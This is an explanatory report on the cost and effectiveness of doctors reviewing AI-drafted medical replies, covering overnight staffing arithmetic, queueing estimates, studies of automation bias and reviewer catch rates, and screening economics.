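The review costs so far are calculated as if a doctor always has another case waiting. At 3 a.m. she may have none for half an hour, but the service still pays her. If it sends her home, every draft the AI writes has to wait until a doctor returns.

### How much demand falls outside clinic hours

Seven in ten US health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). The figure comes from OpenAI's own analysis of anonymised messages, and the company benefits from showing that people need help when clinics are closed.

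The share is also less striking than it sounds. OpenAI counts 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. local time as clinic hours, which leaves 15 hours a day outside them. If people wrote at an even rate around the clock, 62.5% of conversations would fall outside clinic hours, or 73% if clinics also closed at weekends, which the definition doesn't mention. So the figure shows that people ask health questions outside clinic hours, but not that they ask more often at night. Many of the conversations probably take place between 5 p.m. and bedtime, when a doctor is much easier to find than at 3 a.m. Someone who asks ChatGPT a health question also may not want a doctor.

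By OpenAI's count, more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health every day. In the United States, about 580,000 health messages a week come from places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, where patients have few other places to go when the clinic is closed.

There is less evidence about the middle of the night. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a psychotherapy chatbot, and found that use rose at times people associate with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night (Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025)).

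### What it takes to keep one post filled

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If each person works 46 weeks a year, after holidays, illness and training, it takes about 4.75 people. At $120 an hour, this coverage costs about $1.05 million a year, regardless of how many cases the reviewers read.

Shorter hours are much cheaper. On the same assumptions, a post filled from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays needs 1.3 people. Alan's doctor chat in France, open from 7 a.m. to midnight every day, needs 3.4 people per post. Covering the remaining seven hours each night would take another 1.4 people, when the fewest patients write. Doctors also usually want more pay for night hours, which the examples below ignore.

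### Why a quiet night costs so much

Cases arrive at irregular intervals, so a reviewer can fall behind even with more than enough time overall. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate by how much.

Suppose that cases arrive at random, independently of one another, and that a review takes six minutes on average. The lengths follow an exponential distribution, which means that most reviews take less than six minutes and a few take much longer. The service promises a reply within 15 minutes. If λ cases arrive per hour and one reviewer can complete μ per hour (here 10), the share of cases that wait longer than *d* hours for their review to start is

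**(λ / μ) × exp(−(μ − λ) × d)**

The reviewer is busy for a fraction λ/μ of her time. With 8 cases an hour, that is 80%, and 0.8 × exp(−2 × 0.25) gives 49%. When several reviewers share one queue, a longer formula named after A. K. Erlang gives the chance that all of them are busy, and the rest of the calculation is similar.

| Reviewers on duty | Cases per hour | Cost per case | Average wait for review to start | Share waiting more than 15 minutes |
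|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, by day | 8 | $15 | 24 minutes | 49% |
| One, at night | 2 | $60 | 1.5 minutes | 3% |
| Four sharing a queue | 32 | $15 | 4.5 minutes | 8% |

The lone daytime reviewer is cheap, but about half of her patients wait too long because she has little spare time to catch up after a busy spell. A lone reviewer at night is nearly always free when a case comes in, but the service also pays her for the 48 minutes of every hour when she has nothing to review.

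Four reviewers sharing a queue are each as busy as the lone daytime reviewer, so a case still costs $15. But a long case occupies only one reviewer while the other three keep working, and when all four are busy, one finishes every 90 seconds on average. A lone reviewer could match the pool's 8% only by taking at most 3.8 cases an hour, at about $32 each.

These waits end when the review starts, but the service promised a reply, so the review must also finish in time. When review time is included, 61% of the lone daytime reviewer's cases are late, compared with 14% of the night cases and 24% of the pool's. The waits also depend on the assumptions. The average wait for the lone daytime reviewer would halve to 12 minutes if every review took exactly six minutes, and would be longer if all patients wrote after dinner.

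Large services can afford night cover because they still have enough patients at night to keep reviewers busy. Suppose demand at night falls to a quarter of the daytime level. The small service drops from 8 cases an hour to 2 and pays $60 for each. A service four times as large drops from 32 cases an hour to 8. It can put two reviewers on duty for $30 a case, and only about 1% of cases wait more than 15 minutes for a review to start. A service 16 times as large as the small one still has 32 cases an hour at night and can run the four-person pool for $15 a case. A clinic that gets one message a night pays $960 for eight hours of cover to have that message reviewed.

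### Ways to cover the night

A service that can't afford a night reviewer may hold the drafts until morning. In the example, 2 cases an hour from midnight to 8 a.m. leave 16 drafts, or 96 minutes of review. The morning reviewer also gets 8 new cases an hour and can complete only 10, so on her own she would need until about 4 p.m. to clear the backlog. Adding a second reviewer for the first hour and a half would clear it for $180, compared with $960 for a doctor working through the night, but patients would still wait hours for their drafts to be reviewed.

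Such a service can still advertise that it is open 24 hours a day, since anyone can start a chat at any time. An AI that only takes the history and leaves the advice to a later review, as g-AMIE does, fits this arrangement, but a patient who uses it at 2 a.m. gets only an interview. The interview saves time in the morning, and some patients may not mind waiting for the advice. In Alan's 2024 trial, 53 of the 474 patients offered a chat with Mo did not respond within 15 minutes. Lizée and colleagues suspect that these patients expected an answer later and weren't watching the chat.

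A doctor on call sleeps at home and gets up when a case needs her. Standby usually costs less than working time, but it suits only rare calls. If 2 cases an hour arrive at random and she must review each one promptly, she has about a 14% chance of an undisturbed hour. If only one case in ten needs her, she averages 1.6 calls in an eight-hour night and sleeps through about one night in five. On-call cover therefore works for selective review or escalation, but not if she has to approve every case. The patient also has to wait while she wakes up and logs in, and she may not check very carefully so soon after waking.

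Reviewers in other time zones can cover the night during their own daytime. When it is 2 a.m. in New York, it is late afternoon or early evening in Sydney. But a doctor generally needs a licence in the place where the patient is, and few doctors in Sydney are licensed in New York. Even within the US, doctors in Hawaii, where it is still evening, need a New York licence to treat New York patients. A small service can instead buy a share of another company's pool of reviewers, such as SteadyMD's round-the-clock clinicians. Many customers then split the cost of the quiet hours, though the reviewers may know little about each customer's patients.

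A service can also do less at night, for example by limiting the AI to general information or turning away complaints that are likely to need a prescription. It could also send text that doctors approved in advance. Once a doctor has checked a list of warning signs, the AI can send it to any number of patients with nobody on duty. The woman with the bladder infection would learn at 2:10 that she should go to hospital if she has a fever or back pain, and only her prescription would have to wait. However, the advice would not be tailored to her case, and she would still depend on the AI to pick the right text.

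Amazon advertises round-the-clock guidance from an AI assistant to members of One Medical, its primary care business, but the clinicians keep more ordinary hours. Patients who need a clinician can message their care team or book an appointment for the same or the next day. Someone who writes at 2 a.m. may therefore still wait hours to reach one.

The remaining option is for a doctor to review the AI's answer after the patient receives it. The patient doesn't have to wait, but she may act on a mistake before the doctor reads it. That risk depends partly on how soon the doctor looks, and Alan has tried both short and long deadlines.

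### Mo by day and by night

In the 2024 trial, doctors hid 3 of Mo's 1,265 messages and rated another 45 as poor. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one of the 298 completed conversations, but judged no conversation dangerous overall. Lizée and colleagues, most of whom work for Alan, conclude that doctors' oversight is still necessary. They acknowledge that a three-week trial may miss rare but serious errors.

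Patients can read a wrong message before a doctor rates it, because doctors have 15 minutes to rate each one. Mo typically replied in about 12 seconds, and patients typically wrote back in just over a minute. With around four messages from Mo per conversation, a patient could finish the chat in five or six minutes, before the doctor was due to rate the first message. The deadline limits how long a mistake goes uncorrected. That is usually enough if the patient has to wait for a pharmacy to open, but not if she has the wrong tablets at home and takes them straight away.

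Alan could afford such close supervision in the trial because its doctors were already on duty for the rest of the chat service, where patients started just over five conversations an hour while Mo was running. Mo completed about 14 conversations a day, or one for every hour it was open, so a doctor hired only to supervise it would have cost a full hour's pay per conversation.

Because Mo depended on these doctors, it ran during the hours when patients needed it least. Doctors in the comparison group took a median of 4.8 minutes to reply, so Mo saved patients a few minutes per message. It could have saved them hours between midnight and 7 a.m., but it couldn't run then because no doctors were available to check it.

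By March 2026 Alan had changed the arrangement. Under Alan's *Mo Beta Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), a separate AI system examines each reply after Mo generates it and sends a health professional any that may be unsafe. A random sample of about 0.5% of replies also goes to review. Alan's target is to review flagged replies within 15 minutes from 7 a.m. to midnight, and within three hours overnight. If a reply is wrong, the professional can have Mo send a corrected message or can phone the patient.

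Mo can therefore answer at night now, but Alan no longer reviews every message, and its overnight review deadline is 12 times as long as the daytime one. The terms also rule out diagnoses and treatment recommendations at any hour. The woman with the bladder infection would get general information within seconds but no antibiotic. If Mo wrote her something dangerous at 2:10, a professional would read it only if the system flagged it, it fell into the random sample or she reported it. Even then, the professional might not read it until 5:10.

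Alan offers shorter hours in Belgium, where its doctors answer chat messages from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and reply in under 24 hours, according to Alan's *Talk to a doctor via the medical chat or video consultation*. That is 60 hours of cover a week, compared with 119 in France. Belgium is a much smaller country, so there may be fewer patients to share the cost of staffing quiet hours.

### Therabot and other mental health chatbots

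The chatbot Therabot was available around the clock in its trial, and clinicians supervised everything it wrote. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. Users sent it 260 messages on average and spent about 6.2 hours with it. Their symptoms improved more than those of people on the waiting list, though this comparison can't show whether Therabot works better than other support.

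Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. If about half of the 210 people received Therabot, they sent about 26,000 messages, so staff intervened roughly once for every 900. The corrections suggest that staff reviewed replies after users had received them, which would explain how the chatbot could answer in the middle of the night.

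Watching all of these exchanges live would have taken more than six hours per patient, about as long as seven ordinary therapy sessions. Reading them afterwards is faster, and a research team can do it for a hundred people over a few weeks.

Such supervision is rare even in research. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, from 11 countries, of chatbots built for mental health. Only a few studies had human oversight while people used the chatbot, and most of the others reported no human monitoring.

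The exceptions varied in how closely people supervised them. Trained counsellors supervised the chatbot VCounselor in real time throughout its sessions. Therapists monitored ExpandXR, which uses AI characters in augmented reality to let people practise situations they fear, and could stop it at any point. Both can run only while a counsellor or therapist is at work. Clare and Emohaa had human moderators who monitored conversations and read flagged content. This takes less time, but someone must still be on duty to respond quickly to flags. With ComPeer, the researchers only stayed in contact with participants.

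Olisaeloka and colleagues note that their sample includes few commercial products, which may have safeguards that their makers don't publish. But most of the studies were small and early, and supervision is easiest to provide at that stage. The Therabot team reviewed every interaction, but the researchers doubt that any service could do so at scale. They suggest that software sort the conversations and pass the risky ones to people.

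The developers of a generative version of Woebot, another therapy chatbot, relied on automatic filters during the trial and reviewed all the generated text afterward. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* reports that they found no filter failures. This is useful evidence about the software, but a review after the trial comes too late to help anyone who got a bad reply.

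### Messages that cannot wait

A patient with a bladder infection can usually wait until morning for a reply. But a rule that a doctor must approve every reply becomes dangerous when the message is from someone who is thinking of suicide, because the draft awaiting approval may contain the number that person needs to call.

The Therabot researchers warn that generative AI can become dangerous to people in a mental health crisis if no clinician oversees it (Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*, 2026). But a clinician who arrives at 8 a.m. can do little for someone who wrote at 2 a.m., and Alan's three-hour target is also too slow for some messages.

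Some developers and researchers keep people in crisis away from the AI. Five of the 21 studies in the scoping review excluded people with suicidal thoughts. In 2024, Alan's doctors took over when Mo detected signs of mental distress. This handover works only while a human is on duty. If no doctor is available at night, the distressed person in effect gets no answer.

As a fallback, the software usually detects a crisis and shows the number of a helpline or the emergency services. This takes seconds and needs no reviewer, because other organisations staff the phones at night. One assistant in the scoping review switched from ChatGPT to prewritten text pointing to crisis lines when such a topic came up. Clare also blocked further use of the app, which prevents the chatbot from making things worse but takes away what the person had turned to for help.

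All of this depends on the software detecting the crisis. HopeBot, a chatbot that screens for depression, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care. Several other studies described no detailed crisis procedure. Software can also be too sensitive, as Grow Therapy found when its coach raised false alarms.

A reviewer who is on duty can at least read the urgent cases first. In the queueing example, patients wait 24 minutes on average for the lone daytime reviewer. If the AI marks one case in 20 as urgent and she always takes those next, the average wait for those cases falls to about five minutes, while everyone else waits only about a minute longer. The benefit depends on the AI marking the right cases.

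*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a pilot in which a therapy chatbot flagged any mention of self-harm or abuse for immediate human follow-up. To provide that follow-up, the service needs someone on duty whenever the chatbot is open. Therapists were also supposed to get an alert if the chatbot produced harmful content, but no such alert occurred, so the pilot doesn't show how quickly they would have responded.

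Whether a service without night staff should close its chatbot at night depends on what patients would do instead. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite a US survey in which up to one in five adolescents and young adults had used generative AI for mental health advice. If a purpose-built chatbot closes at night, some of its users will probably turn to a general one that no clinician oversees. That is a good reason to stay open only if the purpose-built chatbot is safer, and the researchers warn that it may not be without human oversight and other safeguards.

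Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) rated the risk to teenagers as unacceptable in one app but low or minimal in two others, and found that the better products made better use of people and professional care. Several US states have passed laws on chatbots in clinical care, so companies can't always decide for themselves whether to run a chatbot overnight without staff. Where they can, a chatbot that reliably recognises a crisis and shows the right number is probably better at 2 a.m. than a closed service. After failures like HopeBot's, developers should have to demonstrate that reliability before they leave a chatbot unstaffed overnight.

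## How review weakens as volume grows

A service can always complete more reviews by spending less time on each. How much a review benefits patients depends on its catch rate, *d*, the chance that the reviewer catches a consequential error and corrects it properly. An error is consequential if it could change what happens to the patient, which includes a wrong dose but not a clumsy sentence.

If the AI makes a consequential error in a share *p* of its cases and a doctor reviews all of them, the share of cases in which the error still reaches the patient is

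**p × (1 − d)**

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 drafts contain a consequential error and the reviewing doctor costs $2 a minute. These figures and the catch rates below are invented.

| Minutes per review | Catch rate d | Cost of reviewing 1,000 drafts | Errors caught | Errors that reach patients | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | $8,000 | 12 | 8 | $667 |
| 2 | 60% | $4,000 | 12 | 8 | $333 |
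| 2 | 30% | $4,000 | 6 | 14 | $667 |
| 2 | 10% | $4,000 | 2 | 18 | $2,000 |

Halving the review time is a real saving only if the doctor still catches as many errors as before. If d also falls by half, each caught error costs the same as before and six more errors reach patients. If d drops to 10%, the service spends $4,000 on a check that stops two errors in 20. The throughput multiplier M rises equally in all three faster cases because it measures only the doctor's time.

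### Why reviewers stop noticing

A doctor who reviews 300 drafts in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. That may be enough time to read the draft but not the conversation behind it. She can still spot a misspelled drug name, but she will probably miss a symptom that the patient mentioned and the AI left out, because nothing in the draft points to it.

Omissions like this are common. *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, by Biro and Ratwani, describes a test of two AI tools that listen to a medical visit and write the notes. The 44 draft notes contained 127 errors, and omissions were the most frequent kind. Doctors needed almost four and a half minutes to correct each note. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists judge AI systems' advice on real requests from generalist doctors to specialists.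 Omissions made up more than 80% of the potentially severe errors.

Reviewers also have fewer errors to find as the AI improves. If one draft in 1,000 contains a consequential error, a doctor who reads 300 a day will see one about every three days. If she approved every draft without reading it, she would be right 999 times in 1,000 and might never learn about the error.

Patients can still be safer overall if the AI makes fewer errors. If 2% of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of them, an error reaches 0.8% of patients. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.2% and the catch rate falls to 10%, an error reaches 0.18% of patients. Nearly all of that safety comes from the AI, but the service still pays a doctor to look at every draft.

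The reviewer also has good reason to trust the AI as she sees it get case after case right. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

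Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that early trust from the effect of the suggestion itself. Users would also soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases. Still, most of these specialists went along with the wrong answer even with the image in front of them.

Finally, approving an AI's output takes one click, whereas a doctor who disagrees has to work out the right answer, write it down and perhaps phone the patient. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to check. This is a problem for full review, since patients most need a second opinion in difficult cases.

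### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Health insurance provides an older, extreme example of how review can weaken at high volume. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx flagged claims for tests and treatments that Cigna did not accept for the listed diagnosis. According to ProPublica, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

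PxDx was a fairly simple matching program, not a modern AI model, and it dealt with payment rather than treatment. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the program helped it pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures, and that the check took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care.

Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each. A licensed doctor signed every denial, which may satisfy a rule that a doctor must decide, but nobody can weigh a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. A clinical AI service that measured its reviewers only by how many cases they cleared would give them the same reason to sign off on cases without properly reviewing them.

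### What doctors missed in AI-drafted messages

Biro and Ratwani, who study human error at the US hospital group MedStar Health, were part of a team that tested catch rates directly in a 2025 simulation. Twenty primary care doctors each received 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors:

- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on covid-19 vaccination
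- a reply that understated the urgency of a possible blood clot
- a reply that put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug, when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days

The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, which puts d at roughly one third. Only one doctor caught all four.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* also reports that at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only five of the 20 flagged the ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Several must therefore have edited a draft and left the error in it, so a service can't take an edit as proof that the reviewer found the error.

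The doctors also did not realize how much they had missed. Although 19 of the 20 had let at least one error through, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only twenty doctors and four errors. The result also doesn't show how many of these doctors would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. Some may have taken less care because no real patient was waiting. But more than one draft in five contained an error, far more than a usable service could tolerate, and the researchers suspect that even this rate was too low to keep the doctors alert. With one error in 1,000 drafts, reviewers would have much less reason to look closely.

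Doctors using AI in ordinary practice vary widely in how often they correct its output. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write up their consultations. 41% said they corrected nearly all of the notes, while 16% corrected a tenth of them or fewer. Some tools may be better than others, and about half of the doctors considered the errors minor or insignificant, though they could report only the errors they had noticed.

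### Trained doctors, cited sources and newer models

Erroneous AI suggestions can mislead even physicians trained in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, if they wished. About 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned some of the physicians to suggestions with serious errors inserted, and this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group assigned to error-free suggestions. The trial doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

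Another common proposal is for the AI to show its sources so that the reviewer can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer to each with the sources it cited. The physicians judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer and could change their own.

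With the AI's help, physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But in 48 decisions, the AI contradicted a physician's correct initial answer with a wrong one. When physicians thought none of the sources supported the AI, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions, compared with only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source did.

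The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers came with convincing sources and which with poor ones, so the physicians may have found the sources convincing in cases where they were already unsure. Even so, citations seem to have led physicians to stop checking. The set-up also helped reviewers more than most services would. Each physician had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and so had a position to defend that a doctor who opens a finished draft would not have.

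The AI in this experiment ran on Llama 4 Scout, which did much worse than GPT-5 in the researchers' tests. A stronger model will make fewer mistakes, but they may be harder for a doctor to recognise.

Doctors can make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its suggestion, so not every shared mistake is automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 difficult consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant showed its suggestions during some consultations and ran unseen in the background during the rest. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it reached the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not.

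So a large part of the agreement arose because the same cases were hard for both the doctors and the AI, not because the doctors trusted it. The remaining gap of 17 percentage points may be automation bias, but it was not statistically significant and could be chance. Whatever the cause, a reviewer who tends to err on the same cases as the AI will catch fewer of its errors than her overall accuracy suggests, however conscientious she is.

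Doctors also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Wu and colleagues gave 101 US generalists six cases each and let them use ordinary references for some, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for others, and any tool they liked for the rest. The doctors wrote better plans when AI was available, but they often left out valuable recommendations the AI had made, and their plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. A reviewer who deletes a useful test from a draft makes the patient's care worse, and d doesn't capture this harm because it counts only the errors she fixes.

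### What the reviewers changed in g-AMIE's drafts

Google's simulation of review before release shows both kinds of mistake. Independent doctors compared the diagnoses before and after primary care doctors edited g-AMIE's notes. The edits improved diagnostic quality in four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13 (21.7%).

The reviewers did better with drafts written by people. Their edits improved the diagnosis in 20% of scenarios when one of the younger doctors had taken the history, and in 16.7% when a nurse practitioner or physician assistant had, probably in part because those drafts contained more errors. But g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was also wrong in almost a fifth of scenarios on a separate, automated measure, so the reviewers could have corrected more than the four they did.

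The 13 worse diagnoses would not necessarily have harmed patients. Some edits cut g-AMIE's reasons for a diagnosis, and the independent doctors may have marked notes down for missing them. Vedadi and colleagues also suspect that the usual standards for medical notes, such as brevity, no longer work well when an AI writes them. Across the notes as a whole, the independent doctors found no statistically significant improvement from editing.

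They approved of the reviewer's decision in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios, and most often objected that the doctor had not edited the notes appropriately. The reviewing doctors were experienced, had only a few cases each and knew that researchers were watching. Review produced little improvement even under these conditions, so a doctor with hundreds of drafts to clear is unlikely to do better.

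The reviewers were more useful in other ways. g-AMIE sometimes got the patient's story wrong. In one case it missed a pain in the upper right abdomen, which was part of why it rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewers consistently corrected such confabulations. They also often added tests or moved the patient to more urgent care.

### Material that nobody opens

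Doctors sometimes don't get to read the case at all. In the Beth Israel study, clinicians were supposed to receive AMIE's transcript and summary before each appointment. They returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those (27%) they said they had not had a chance to read the material. The true share may be higher, since clinicians who had read nothing had less to report and may have skipped the survey.

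Brodeur and colleagues blame the way the transcripts were delivered. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and email it to the clinician. They expect better integration to solve much of this problem. Patients did not depend on clinicians reading the transcripts, because a supervisor had watched every chat and the clinician examined the patient anyway.

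Where patients do depend on review, unread cases reduce the share of errors caught. If reviewers catch 60% of errors in the cases they read but never open 27% of cases, they catch only 44% overall. Review before release can partly prevent this, because the software can hold a message until a doctor has opened the case, though it cannot ensure that the doctor reads it.

### What might keep the catch rate up

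Toro-Tobon calls it a fragile assumption that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably correct an AI's errors. The evidence mostly supports him, but doctors in some settings resist wrong suggestions well. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI that helps pathologists read lung tissue. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Only 12 readings, at most a tenth of the wrong predictions, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

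That is not a catch rate of 90%, since some pathologists may have been wrong with or without the AI, but it is far better than the mammogram result. Pathologists have to examine the tissue to do their job, so the AI adds an opinion to work they already do. The doctor reviewing an overnight chat, however, has not met the patient and sees only what the AI asked about.

Doctors also seem not to copy an AI's output wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's report on the patient with notes by doctors who had not. A classification program could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the doctors' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. These results don't show how often the doctors would have caught a mistake in the report.

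The best argument for keeping a reviewer may be that she knows things the AI doesn't. At Beth Israel, doctors who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE's and the clinicians' plans about equally appropriate and safe, but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. A clinician knows which test the clinic can do this week and which treatment this patient will follow. Wu and colleagues also found that doctors and AI each suggested appropriate steps that the other had left out. They calculate that if the doctors had added the AI's useful suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have been better than either set alone.

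Changing what reviewers see on screen might help them find errors. Biro and Ratwani suggest highlighting critical parts of a draft, such as medicine names. This would probably have helped with the misspelled medicine, but software cannot highlight a diagnosis that the AI never considered. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a model that showed the tools it used with one that showed only its reasoning. Physicians trusted some wrong answers and distrusted some right ones from both models, but did so significantly less often when they could see the tools. Explanations do not always reduce such misjudgements, as the supportive-looking citations in Chanda and colleagues' experiment show.

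A trial led by Lahore University of Management Sciences is designed to test a different aid. According to DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians see the model's usual accuracy as a reference point and a coloured confidence signal for each case. The signal can direct attention to the right cases only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, but Wu and colleagues warn that current models cannot reliably indicate their own uncertainty.

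Protected time is the most obvious remedy, but it has the least direct evidence. None of these experiments randomly assigned doctors to light or heavy caseloads, so they cannot show how quickly d falls as the queue grows or how much an extra minute per case would restore it. The doctors in Biro and Ratwani's study missed two-thirds of the errors in a queue of only 18 drafts, which suggests that time pressure is not the whole problem.

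A service could measure this by adding drafts with known errors to the reviewers' queue and counting how many the reviewers catch at 50, 100 and 300 cases a day. It would have to make sure that none of these drafts reached a patient. The test would take some expert time. Without it, the service would know how many cases its doctors approve but could only guess at d.

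## When a human check is worth its price

Once a service has estimated its catch rate, it can compare the harm that a review prevents with everything the review costs. Reviewing a case is worthwhile when

**p × d × L > c + w + h**

- *p* is the chance that the AI's output contains a consequential error.
- *d* is the catch rate.
- *L* is the loss averted when the reviewer catches the error.
- *c* is the cost of the review.
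- *w* is the expected harm from making the patient wait for it. (In the earlier cost formula, *w* was the reviewer's pay.)
- *h* is the expected harm from wrong corrections, when the reviewer spoils an answer that was right.

If the AI makes several kinds of error, the service calculates p × d × L for each kind and adds the results. Doctors may catch nearly every misspelled drug name but few of the emergencies the AI misses, so an average catch rate can make a review look more useful than it is.

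Comparing the price of a human check with the harm it prevents requires putting a price on that harm. Health economists often measure harm to patients in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health, and assign each QALY a monetary value. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening for diabetic retinopathy in rural China*, valued a QALY at one to three times China's yearly output per person, or about $10,000 to $31,000. At that value, an error that takes half a year of healthy life from a patient would be a loss of roughly $5,000 to $15,000.

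### A hay fever question and a changing mole

Suppose a man asks an AI service whether he can take his hay fever tablet in the evening instead of the morning. A woman sends the same service a photo of a mole that has changed shape, and the AI drafts a reply saying it looks harmless. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Hay fever question | Changing mole |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a consequential error, p | 0.5% | 1% |
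| Catch rate, d | 50% | 40% |
| Loss averted per caught error, L | $200 | $50,000 |
| **Average loss prevented, p × d × L** | **$0.50** | **$200** |
| Cost of review, c | $4 | $20 |
| Harm from waiting, w | $0.10 | $5 |
| Harm from wrong corrections, h | $0.10 | $30 |
| **Total cost, c + w + h** | **$4.20** | **$55** |

Reviewing the hay fever answer costs $4.20 and prevents an average loss of $0.50. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent an average loss of only $1. The review would pay for itself only if the AI got more than 4.2% of such answers wrong, and a service with that error rate on simple questions should probably fix the AI first.

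Reviewing the mole is worth far more than it costs, even though the reviewer misses most of the AI's errors. It stops being worthwhile if the reviewer's catch rate falls to 11% or the AI's error rate falls to about one in 360.

Whether a check is worth its price also depends on when the patient writes. In the earlier staffing example, a lone reviewer on a quiet night cost $60 per case, compared with $15 by day, so a check that is worth paying for at noon may not be at 3 a.m. If the message is about chest pain, p and L may both be high, but waiting an hour for a reviewer to approve the advice to call an ambulance could do more harm than the review prevents. Review after release avoids the wait but reduces L, since some patients will already have acted on the mistake.

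Better AI reduces p but not h, because the reviewer then sees more correct answers that she could make wrong. In Google's simulation, the doctors' edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved. If all these changes had been equally serious, editing the diagnoses would have failed the test even if the doctors had worked for free.

### Why removing the human raised costs in Singapore

Removing the person who reviews the hay fever answer saves her pay. But removing the human reviewer from a screening programme can raise the total cost, because the AI's false alarms send healthy people to specialists.

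The best-known example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can lead to blindness. Screening programmes photograph patients' retinas, and trained graders use the images to decide who needs to see a specialist.

In *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*, Xie, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) modelled three ways of grading the images of 39,006 patients screened in Singapore in 2015. In *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues (2025) list the accuracy figures used in the model. Specificity is the share of healthy people a test correctly clears, so a specificity of 81.8% means 182 false positives per 1,000 healthy people.

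| Who grades the images | Yearly cost per patient | Specificity | False positives per 1,000 healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | $77 | 99.2% | 8 |
| AI, then human graders for flagged images | $62 | 99.6% | 4 |
| AI alone | $66 | 81.8% | 182 |

In diabetic retinopathy screening, AI alone was cheaper than human graders but more expensive than AI with a human check. Muoio reports in *AI-augmented diabetic retinopathy screening programs cheaper than human grading* that the combined approach cut grading costs by 74%. The remaining quarter paid for people to recheck the flagged images. This prevented 178 unnecessary specialist visits per 1,000 healthy people, and those visits would have cost more than the grading.

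When Xie and colleagues varied their assumptions, the specificity of the AI working alone had the largest effect on the cost difference, according to *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening* (Nakayama, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023).

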